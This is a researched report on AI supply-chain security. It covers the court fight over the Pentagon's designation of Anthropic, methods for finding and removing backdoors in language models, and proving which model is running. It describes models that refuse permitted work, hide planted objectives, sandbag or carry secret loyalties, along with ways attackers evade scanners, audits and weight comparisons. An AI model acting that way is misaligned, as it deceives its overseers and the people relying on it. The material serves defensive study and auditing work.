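On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a model already in use. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design"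 to stop the model from doing permitted work, according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority held that the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and did not doubt the company's good intentions.

The majority also worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) had made a similar argument against the California decision, saying that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for commanders. Anthropic answers that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

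The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic had told the Pentagon what it would not allow, so her distinction is close to the one between poisoning a model and openly restricting its use.

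The two rulings apply different laws, so they conflict less than they seem to. The law in the California case concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". The appeals court held that the law in its own case requires no bad motive, and said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions.

Anthropic's evidence answers the fear of remote interference but not the fear of a backdoor, which would already be in the weights when the model arrived and which the Pentagon's tests might miss. Every other company's models carry the same risk, so it is a good reason for the Pentagon to be careful with all its suppliers but not to single out Anthropic. To justify doing that, the government had to rely on its view of whether the company could be trusted.

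On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

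### Whether distrust reduces use

Federal agencies began to drop Claude within hours of the government's announcement. The government's personnel office blocked access immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. But the agencies were obeying a presidential order, so their response doesn't show what they would have done if they had only doubted the models.

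The government distrusted Anthropic but still used its technology. The Defense Department declared the company a security risk in March. In April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, and NASA began deploying Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for cybersecurity work, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling. Presumably officials thought the model was too useful to go without.

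Programmers have not stopped using AI. CrowdStrike cites a 2025 survey in which up to 90% of developers used AI coding tools, and JetBrains' 2026 survey found 90% using coding agents every week. The surveys used different questions, so comparing them cannot show a trend, but there is no sign in either that the DeepSeek findings or the LiteLLM theft drove many people away.

This is weak evidence about distrust itself, because many programmers may never have heard of either incident and others have to use the tools their employers choose. To find out whether distrust reduces use, researchers would need to ask the same people about both over time. They would also need to ask how people use the tools, because a programmer who loses confidence in a coding agent may keep using it every day but stop letting it work unsupervised.

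## Finding and removing a backdoor in a finished model

Testing a model before relying on it works well for finding common faults. If a model gives bad advice in 7% of its answers, a tester who asks 100 questions will almost certainly see some. A backdoor is far harder to find because the tester doesn't know the trigger.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the trigger is three particular tokens in a row. There are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible triggers. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 32 years, and a fourth token would raise that to about 3.2 million years. The tester must also recognise the payload, which is easy if the model starts writing gibberish but hard if it leaves one permission check out of a working program.

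A defender who has the model's weights can search them for signs of a backdoor instead of guessing. Whether a backdoor always leaves such signs is partly a mathematical question.

### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no practical test can detect certain backdoors. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications.

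Their first method uses a digital signature, the same tool that ties a file to its publisher. The company adds a part to the model that treats each application as a message *m* followed by a possible signature *s*, which an applicant could hide in the last digits of the amount requested. If the original model *h* answers +1 or −1, the backdoored model answers

−*h*(*m*, *s*) if *s* is a valid signature of *m*, and *h*(*m*, *s*) otherwise.

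Only someone with the company's secret key can make a valid signature. To find an application on which the two models disagree, a tester would have to forge a signature, which a good signature scheme makes impractical. Anyone who can only send queries therefore can't tell the models apart. Even a tester who watches applicants use the backdoor can't use it for a new application, because each signature is valid for only one message.

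This works for any classifier, but someone who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, which the researchers made no effort to hide. That person still couldn't produce a working trigger, but would have good reason to reject the model.

Their second result does cover inspection of the weights, for much simpler networks. In one version the model computes

*h*(*x*) = sign of Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)).

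Training sets only the weights *w*ᵢ, while the numbers *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random and stay fixed. In outline, the attacker picks a secret list of numbers *k* and chooses each *g*ᵢ so that *g*ᵢ · *k* is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which flips its sign and so reverses the answer. Anyone who doesn't know *k* would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard in order to tell the *g*ᵢ from ordinary random numbers, though that belief is worth rechecking after the 2026 advances in cryptography. The attacker can follow the agreed recipe on the agreed data and cheat only in the choice of random numbers.

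Neither result shows that every poisoned language model is undetectable. The second covers networks with a single hidden layer of random features, while a language model has many layers and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training. Both methods also require the attacker to build the model. Someone who plants comments on websites can't choose a developer's random numbers or add a signature checker. The researchers expect poisoned data to leave traces a defender could detect.

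*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models, but its proof relies on obfuscation, which scrambles a network so that nobody can work out how it reaches its answers. The weights people usually download are hard to read but not scrambled this way. Still, the theorems mean that a clean scan can never completely clear a model whose maker is under suspicion.

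### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to disarm a backdoor that nobody can find. One remedy in the 2022 paper is to run the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. If the trigger is a small change to the input, the noise masks it. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a bigger change, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

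*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some tasks a defender can weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it or seeing the model's weights. The method uses random self-reducibility. In the simplest case, the right answer is a linear function *f* of the input. To find *f*(*x*), the defender picks a random *r*, gets the model's outputs for *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtracts the second from the first. If *r* is equally likely to be any possible input, so is *x* + *r*, and a trigger hidden in *x* never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the defender's result is wrong at most 2% of the time.

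However, the task must have this kind of mathematical structure. Nobody knows how to split a request to repair a program into random-looking questions whose answers can be combined into the repair.

### Reconstructing the trigger

For language models, defenders have to rely on methods without such proofs. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, makes use of the fact that models memorise some of their training data. Poisoned models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks tokens. It then looks for strings that keep recurring in the output and scores each candidate *x* by

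*L*(*x*) = γ*L*ₐ(*x*) + δ*L*ₑ(*x*) + ζ*L*_d(*x*),

where a low score is suspicious and γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. *L*ₐ measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate inside the model, which is unusually little for a trigger. *L*ₑ measures how varied the possible answers are, since a trigger tends to narrow them. *L*_d is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The scanner tries the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

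The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). False alarms matter on a site like Hugging Face, where even a 1% rate would flag 40,000 of four million models.

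The search is easier when a backdoor also responds to inexact versions of its trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. If one token is enough, there are only 100,000 candidates to try instead of 10¹⁵ or more. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner's best candidate didn't resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

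Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload. This is true of the search, but the final step looks for particular payloads, with one test for repeated text and another for insecure code. Both tests might miss a backdoor that made a model recommend one company's products. An attacker could also try to evade the scanner by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best on fixed responses and should be only one of several defences.

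The scanner may do even worse when the trigger is a subject or an attitude. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times, and only one output was related to the backdoor. They tested the idea behind the scanner rather than the scanner itself, which prompts the model differently and varies its settings much more.

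In a larger test, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights and assumed instead that the defender knows which bad behaviour to look for. They tried about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger on about 150 prompts each, then ranked these candidates by how often the behaviour appeared. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

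The researchers put the trigger on the list themselves, so this shows only that a defender can often recognise a trigger after trying it. In practice, the defender may not think to try it. This is a small problem for single tokens, since testing a whole vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 15 million answers, but testing every pair would take 1.5 trillion.

Hughes and colleagues also tried three methods that use the model's own calculations to guide the search for prompts that produce the behaviour. None recovered the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals without using the backdoor. Jailbreaks also caused false alarms in the ranking. In one model, a typical random token made it comply with 53% of harmful requests, and in another the real trigger ranked 345th. Filtering tokens by how much they suppressed the internal mechanism behind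 refusals removed most of these false candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers.

Triggers based on meaning can extend to related terms, which helps the defender. One model learned its backdoor from phrases that referred to Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, up to 97% of the time. A tester could have found it by trying the names of American presidents. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to a trigger of this kind. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models.

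### Reading the model's internal activity

Another approach is to detect the backdoor when the attacker uses the trigger. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in this list *h* by the matching number in a fixed list *v*, then adds up the results to get a score. Researchers choose *v* by comparing the activations for contrasting texts, some suggesting good behaviour and others bad, so they don't need to know the trigger. A high score means the activations resemble those for the texts suggesting bad behaviour.

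MacDiarmid and colleagues tried this in 2024 on models with known backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that their AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one more than 99% of the time.

Even a highly accurate probe for triggered prompts may raise mostly false alarms, because triggers may be extremely rare in use. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and one prompt in a million contains the trigger. In 100 million prompts, it would catch 99 of the 100 triggers and raise about a million false alarms. An operator could still use the probe to pause an agent before a risky command, where an unnecessary pause does little harm, but an alarm would not prove that the model has a backdoor.

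The probe may also fail on a different family of models, or on one that an attacker has trained to evade it, and it doesn't show how to remove what it detects. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features could suppress it.

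### Comparing weights with a trusted copy

If the original model is available, a defender can learn more from a comparison than that somebody has fine-tuned the copy. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, subtract the original's weights from the suspect's and break the difference into separate parts:

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to an internal pattern *v* by adding the direction *u* to the model's state, with strength σ. The researchers take the strongest parts in each layer, estimate how each *u* would affect the model's output, and list the words it makes most likely. If someone has trained a model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of one of these lists.

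Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this on five backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights. They trained one backdoor in two ways, then added a disguised version of each of the resulting six, for 12 cases in total. In 11 cases, the best method ranked a word that hinted at the backdoor among its top ten. They call this a way to compare methods rather than a detector, because they knew which words to look for. A real auditor would get 16 ranked lists for every layer and have to decide whether anything in them was suspicious.

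Researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method designed to find the trigger ranked it just as highly in the controls. The method had found text that training made the model sensitive to, whether or not that text caused harm, so an auditor would have to test each candidate before reporting a backdoor.

An attacker can evade these comparisons too. When fine-tuning penalised the model for behaving differently from the original on clean prompts, methods that compare outputs or activations missed the backdoors, but comparing weights still revealed them. Reordering the model's neurons hid the backdoors from the weight comparison but not from the other methods, because it makes the weights look different everywhere without changing what the model does. A defender could probably undo a simple reordering, since each neuron still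 resembles its counterpart in the original model.

Hiding a backdoor this way can make it less effective. When Hughes and colleagues trained models to match the original on clean prompts, backdoors that gave answers a negative tone still worked about 68% of the time. That figure excludes the largest model they tried, which had 8 billion weights and stopped working properly. Backdoors that suppressed refusals worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% when not hidden this way.

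None of these comparisons helps if the original is itself poisoned.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden objective into a model and another tries to discover it. The auditors don't know the objective, so their success is better evidence than a method's success on backdoors its inventors planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded in a 2025 game.

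One game gives few results, so Sheshadri and colleagues automated the auditor. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each version and submitted ten guesses. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which had another model write many openings for the tested version to complete, raised this to 58.0%.

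Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With that tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs when the suspect model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less when the model had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all after the stronger of two kinds of training not to confess. Tools that read the model's internals were less useful overall than better questioning.

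Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behavior, so these results don't measure how often an auditor would raise a false alarm. An auditor could submit ten guesses and succeed with only one correct, and on a clean model all ten would be wrong. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger model might do considerably better.

Human auditors still had the advantage in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studied models that deliberately perform below their ability. The game involved only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to produce a reliable detection rate. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that audits can also miss hidden aims that appear only in narrow circumstances.

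### Removal since the Sleeper Agents study

Much of the pessimism about removing backdoors stems from Anthropic's 2024 Sleeper Agents study. Hubinger and colleagues planted one backdoor that made a model repeat a hostile sentence after a marker, and another that made it write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. They tried fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and teach the model to respond well to them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, adversarial training even made them harder to detect, probably because the models learned to tell the real trigger from prompts that merely resembled it.

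Later work has had more success. One method provokes the bad behaviour by disturbing the model's activations, so trainers don't have to find a prompt that causes it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even when the trainers didn't know the trigger.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a way to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. The defender first plants a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger, hoping it will displace the original, and then trains the model to forget the harmless one. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors and the second removed almost all the rest. The original never persisted when both triggers were of the same type. When the researchers planted up to four backdoors together, the first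 step erased only about 36%. When they removed one whose trigger they knew, eight of the 60 others survived, so an attacker who plants several has a fair chance of keeping one.

Cutting out parts of the network is less promising. Hughes and colleagues expected backdoors to occupy a smaller part of a model than its general abilities do. Removing half the attention heads, the parts that relate tokens to one another, cut the success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals from about 21% to 10%, but it also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. For backdoors that produced negative answers, the success rate rose from 46% to between 61% and 81% after 90% of the network was deleted, even though the models were by then only guessing on the test.

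### Choosing a remedy

Further clean training is the easiest remedy, because the developer doesn't need to know anything about the backdoor. For a model with 7 or 8 billion weights it can be very cheap, given that ProjectDiscovery's poisoning run at that size cost about $8. But it provides little assurance, because the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted faded at very different speeds, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't test whether one is gone. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that the standard training method doesn't change it. A customer would probably notice, though, because fine-tuning would no longer teach the model anything.

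Targeted unlearning costs about as much and gives better assurance, but it usually requires the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the poisoned model as its own teacher. These models write by filling in blanks rather than by adding one token at a time, but the principle is general. A frozen copy *T* sees a prompt *x* without the trigger *t*, and training adjusts a second copy *S* to reduce

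*D*(*T*(*x*), *S*(*x* + *t*)) + *D*(*T*(*x*), *S*(*x*)),

where *D* measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. The first term teaches the model to ignore the trigger, and the second keeps its normal behaviour unchanged. The defender needs neither a clean model nor correct answers.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights instead. It also assumes that the defender knows the trigger, so either method could be used after a scan has found one. The defender can then check that the trigger no longer works, which nobody can do after general clean training. The check covers only that trigger, and a model may have others.

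Retraining from scratch discards every weight but costs far more. It would cost $2.75 million for a model like Olmo 3 and presumably many times that for the largest commercial models. Someone who downloaded an altered copy of an open-weight model can get the same benefit for almost nothing by going back to the developer's release, provided that release is clean.

A developer needs to know how the poison got in to be confident that retraining will remove the backdoor. If an intruder altered the finished weights, training again from clean data and code removes it. If the poison came from a few hundred web pages, the developer has to find them and remove them from the training data first, or the new model could learn the same backdoor.

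## Proving where a model came from and which model is running

To trace poison back to its source, a developer needs reliable records of how it made the model. Customers need evidence too, because they can't tell from a model's answers what it was trained on, and they can't see which model an online service is running.

### Whether a file is the one its maker published

A large model comes as a bundle of files that includes the weights, settings and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. An attacker could alter any of them, so NVIDIA, which distributes models through its NGC website, signs a manifest that lists every file with its hash. A user checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. This takes little time. Beam's 501 billion weights, at two bytes each, come to about a terabyte, which a computer that hashes a gigabyte a second could check in about 17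 minutes.

The user also has to know that the public key belongs to the maker. A company can get a certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, to vouch for its key. If the company vouches for its own key instead, a stranger learns only that the same key signed each release. Signers who use Sigstore, a free public service that NVIDIA's format also supports, don't have to guard a long-lived key. The signer logs in through an existing account, such as a work email address, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the account to a temporary key, which the signer throws away after use. However, anyone who takes over the account can sign releases in the owner's name.

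Sigstore also records signatures in a public log. The log's software hashes every entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. Changing an old entry would change that last hash, so outside observers who keep copies of it could detect the change. The log's operator can prove that the log contains a particular entry by supplying one hash for each round of pairing. Thirty hashes are enough for a billion entries, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion.

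A key's owner can check a log for signatures they never made, though the log can't stop a thief from signing a poisoned model. Browsers rely on similar logs for the certificates that identify websites, and Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* credits them with making it hard to use a stolen key undetected. Firefox also receives lists of certificates it should stop accepting. These lists let Mozilla protect users within three hours of the disclosure of an incident at the certificate authority eMudhra in November 2026. A program that checks a model's signature only at download would miss a later withdrawal of this kind.

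A valid signature shows who signed a model, but not that the model is harmless. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in their October 2026 guidance that modifying a model can weaken its safeguards. But whoever modifies it can sign the result in their own name, and the signature will pass every check. PoisonGPT's makers could have signed their model under the misspelt name they chose, and the signature would have helped only users who noticed the missing letter. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, so its signature would also cover a backdoor planted earlier.

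Signatures can still show who handled a model. If everyone who modifies a copy signs the hashes of the original and modified versions together, a user can trace the chain back to the developer. NVIDIA's format can also include details such as training settings, but a signature on those shows only who supplied them.

### Whether the declared data produced the model

A developer can make its training records hard to falsify by hashing each batch of data as the model trains on it and sending the hashes to a log run by another organisation. The data can stay private, and an auditor can later ask to see particular batches and check them against the logged hashes. At 32 bytes each, one hash for every step of Open-1B's training would fill only 2.6 megabytes, though the developer also has to keep the data. The log guarantees that nobody has changed the entries since they were recorded, but it doesn't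 stop an insider from training the model on an extra batch without logging it.

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed a way to check the training itself, called proof-of-learning. The developer saves the weights at intervals and records the data and settings used in between. A checker loads one saved copy, repeats the recorded steps and compares the resulting weights *w*′ with the next saved copy *w*. The record passes if

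|*w*′ − *w*| ≤ δ,

where δ is a tolerance for rounding differences between machines. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original training, so the checker repeats only some intervals, such as those in which the weights changed most.

Other researchers soon forged such training records. They adjusted data points slightly until training on them seemed to lead from one invented copy of the model to the next, which took far less work than real training. These forgeries would help someone claim credit for a model they hadn't trained. A poisoner has an easier job, because the record is nearly all true and only needs to hide a little undeclared data. A few extra documents in a batch of several million tokens may move the weights by less than δ, and the checker may never rerun the training intervals they affect.

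Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data in 2023. It relies on a model predicting text unusually well for a short time after training on it. If a saved copy of the model predicts the data it supposedly just trained on no better than other text, the developer's training record is probably false. This check takes much less computing than repeating the training, and it is good at exposing a developer who never used some of the declared data. But 250 undeclared documents would hardly change how well the model predicts the declared ones.

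The same proposal has the developer commit in advance to a random seed, the number from which a program derives all its random choices. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that rigged random numbers can hide a backdoor, and Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that the order of clean examples can be enough to plant one in an image classifier. If the seed comes from something like a public lottery, drawn after the developer has committed to the data and code, the developer can't choose the random numbers or the order.

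Repeatable training, which Gensyn used for Open-1B, removes the need for a tolerance. A single undeclared document would almost certainly change some of the weights, and the hashes would no longer match. Gensyn's saved copies divide the run into about 810 stretches. If someone had scattered 250 undeclared documents at random, about 27% of the stretches would contain at least one, and a checker who repeated ten stretches would have about a 95% chance of finding a mismatch. If all 250 were in one stretch, the chance would drop to 10 in 810, or 1.2%. Poison concentrated in one stretch might fade before training ended, unless the attacker put it near the end, so a sensible checker would always repeat the last few stretches.

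The fivefold slowdown is a serious drawback for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. Repeating the training run also can't reveal poison in the declared data.

### Forethought's three plans

Many of the people who could falsify a company's records work there, so the records are only as reliable as its internal security. Forethought's note on secret loyalties describes three levels of security. Under Plan C, a company audits its finished models. Under Plan B, it also prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model for one with different weights or instructions. Plan A adds a tamper-proof record of all the training data. In January 2026 the author suspected that the leading companies were at Plan C.

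Better audits wouldn't protect a Plan C company from an insider who swaps in a disloyal copy, because nobody audits the copy.

At a Plan B company the disloyal model itself has to pass the audit, but the attacker can slip in unrecorded data. The author expects that Plan B will eventually be insufficient and suggests research that might make it safer in the meantime. For example, a company could train ten passwords of its own into a model, then train them out and hope that the attacker's unknown password disappears with them. Experiments in which a harmless backdoor displaced hidden ones give this idea some support, although those backdoors were much simpler than a secret loyalty.

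With Plan A's record, the company can filter the data before training or use it to guide an audit afterwards. The note describes an attack that might still succeed, in which an insider copies the half-trained model, fine-tunes the copy to be disloyal and calculates the difference between the two sets of weights, then searches for innocent-looking data that would push the real model in the same direction. The record would be complete and accurate, and every document in it would look harmless. The author suggests treating data created partway through training with extra caution, and adding it only after checking where it came from. The company could also keep the details of its filters from most staff, so that an insider can't practise against them.

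The author considers Plan A the best long-term protection but would give Plan B about 55% of additional research effort, Plan A 40% and Plan C 5%. If superhuman AI arrives within a few years, the author argues, companies will most likely have to rely on Plan B because they won't yet have built the systems Plan A needs. This split is sensible for research, but a company deciding what to build should start by preventing swaps, because otherwise an attacker can bypass both the audits and the records.

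### Whether a service is running the stated model

Customers of an online service never receive the weights, so they can't hash them. The provider might save money by running a compressed copy, or an intruder might replace the model with a poisoned one.

Hardware attestation relies on a chip that holds a secret key installed at the factory. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software it loads, and that software can hash the weights before loading them. The customer sends a random number, and the chip signs a report containing the hashes and that number, so the customer can tell that the report is new. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with published ones. A developer can publish the hash of a model while keeping its weights secret, so customers could at least confirm that they are all getting the same model.

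In 2024 tests, the protected mode of NVIDIA's H100 chip slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%. The customer still has to trust the hardware. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which they placed equipment costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and used it to extract secret keys and forge attestation reports. The attack requires physical access to the server, which an outside hacker rarely has but the service provider always does. Attestation therefore protects customers less against a dishonest provider than against an outside hacker.

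A zero-knowledge proof can show which model produced an answer without requiring a trusted chip. The provider publishes a commitment *c*, a short string that fixes the weights *W* without revealing them. It can then send a proof with its answer *y* to a prompt *x*, showing that it knows weights matching *c* and that running the model with those weights on *x* gives *y*.

The customer can check such a proof much faster than they could repeat the calculation, because a random test exposes nearly any error. Suppose the provider says that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. The customer picks a random list *r* and tests whether

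*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

For tables with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications, while multiplying *A* and *B* in the usual way takes about 69 billion. Practical systems combine tests like this with cryptography that keeps the weights hidden.

Producing the proof is the slow part. In 2024, Sun and colleagues took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, which a graphics chip normally completes in about a second or less. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Newer systems are faster, but if a proof takes around a thousand times as long as the answer, a provider can realistically prove only a small sample of its answers.

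Sampling would expose frequent cheating. If 5% of answers came from a different model, and the customer chose 60 answers to check after receiving them all, the customer would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). An intruder who switched models for a few chosen requests would probably escape detection. A backdoor in the committed weights would pass every check, because the proof confirms only that the provider used those weights.

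Customers can test a service without the provider's help if they have a trusted copy of the model. They send the same prompts to both many times and compare the answers. One common measure is

*M* = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*),

where *k* scores how similar two answers are, *x* and *x*′ come from the service, and *y* and *y*′ come from the trusted copy. If both are running the same model, *M* should be close to zero. Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a test of this kind in 2024 on 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights. Compression or different settings could explain this, so it is no evidence of poisoning.

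These tests are useful to a customer who suspects a provider of substituting a cheaper model. They are much less useful for detecting a backdoor, because it leaves ordinary answers almost unchanged. A dishonest provider might also recognise the test prompts and send them to the advertised model.

### Whether anyone can forge the signatures

Signed files, public logs and attestation reports all depend on digital signatures. Someone who could forge a developer's signature without the secret key could pass off a poisoned model as genuine. In 2026, AI systems found weaknesses in some of the mathematics meant to prevent such forgery.

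RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, uses a public number *N* that is the product of two secret primes. The signer turns the file's hash into a number *m* by adding padding, which is extra data meant to make forgery harder, and finds a signature *s* such that

*s*ᵉ leaves the remainder *m* when divided by *N*,

where *e* is also public. Anyone can check this, but finding *s* without knowing the primes is impractical if *N* is large enough.

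Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had reduced the computing needed to attack 1024-bit RSA keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). According to a Russian news report, *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), padding stops protecting a signature if the attacker controls about half or more of the block to be signed. The new forgery method is 1,600 times better than the best earlier attack and needs less than a thousandth of the computing required to factor the key. The agents also found a way to factor keys in bulk that reduces the average computing needed for each further key to a thirtieth. Nothing in the report's text supports its headline, which says that the encryption was broken in seconds.

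Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure against both methods, and Mozilla says the move to that minimum came in 2014. The danger is therefore mostly to old equipment and to archives that still accept old signatures.

A separate attack, published in September, targets "raw" RSA, which signs any number it receives without padding it first. According to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, the attack cuts the work for a 1024-bit key from 2⁸⁰ operations to 2⁶⁵, which a state might manage, and for a 2048-bit key from 2¹¹² to 2⁹⁰. Some security chips and code-signing systems use raw RSA, but an attacker must first get the device to answer billions of queries, which the operator of a well-run service would notice.

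*AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, in The Straits Times, reports that late-November rumours that AI had broken 2048-bit RSA did not prove true. It also reports that in September an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help break a smaller, 896-bit RSA challenge in about ten days on thousands of chips.

On December 2 the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described the weaknesses as mathematical and not an immediate threat to the public, and said they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name the cryptographic schemes at risk.

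Elliptic curves, the basis of many modern signatures, may no longer be secure. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. One of them, P-256, appears in slightly more than half of the hundreds of millions of website certificates issued in November, according to figures in CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announces that from March 15, 2027, Chrome will no longer trust certificate authorities that sign with P-256. Mozilla has no inside information but assumes that well-funded states may now be able to break at least one widely used system.

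None of this confirms that anyone can forge a P-256 signature. Cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi told CNA that the browser makers' actions do not suggest they believe a practical break exists today. As of December 5, 1024-bit RSA and raw RSA were the only signature schemes in current use with publicly described attacks of practical concern, each under particular conditions.

The suspicion still matters for AI models because Sigstore uses P-256 by default for signers' temporary keys, and Intel's server chips use it to sign attestation reports. AMD and NVIDIA use a larger curve, P-384, for attestation, which Valsorda thinks might do as a stopgap. A state that could forge P-256 signatures would still have to get an altered model to its victims, and an entry in a public log might alert the real developer. But a forged attestation report goes only to the customer, so nobody else could notice it.

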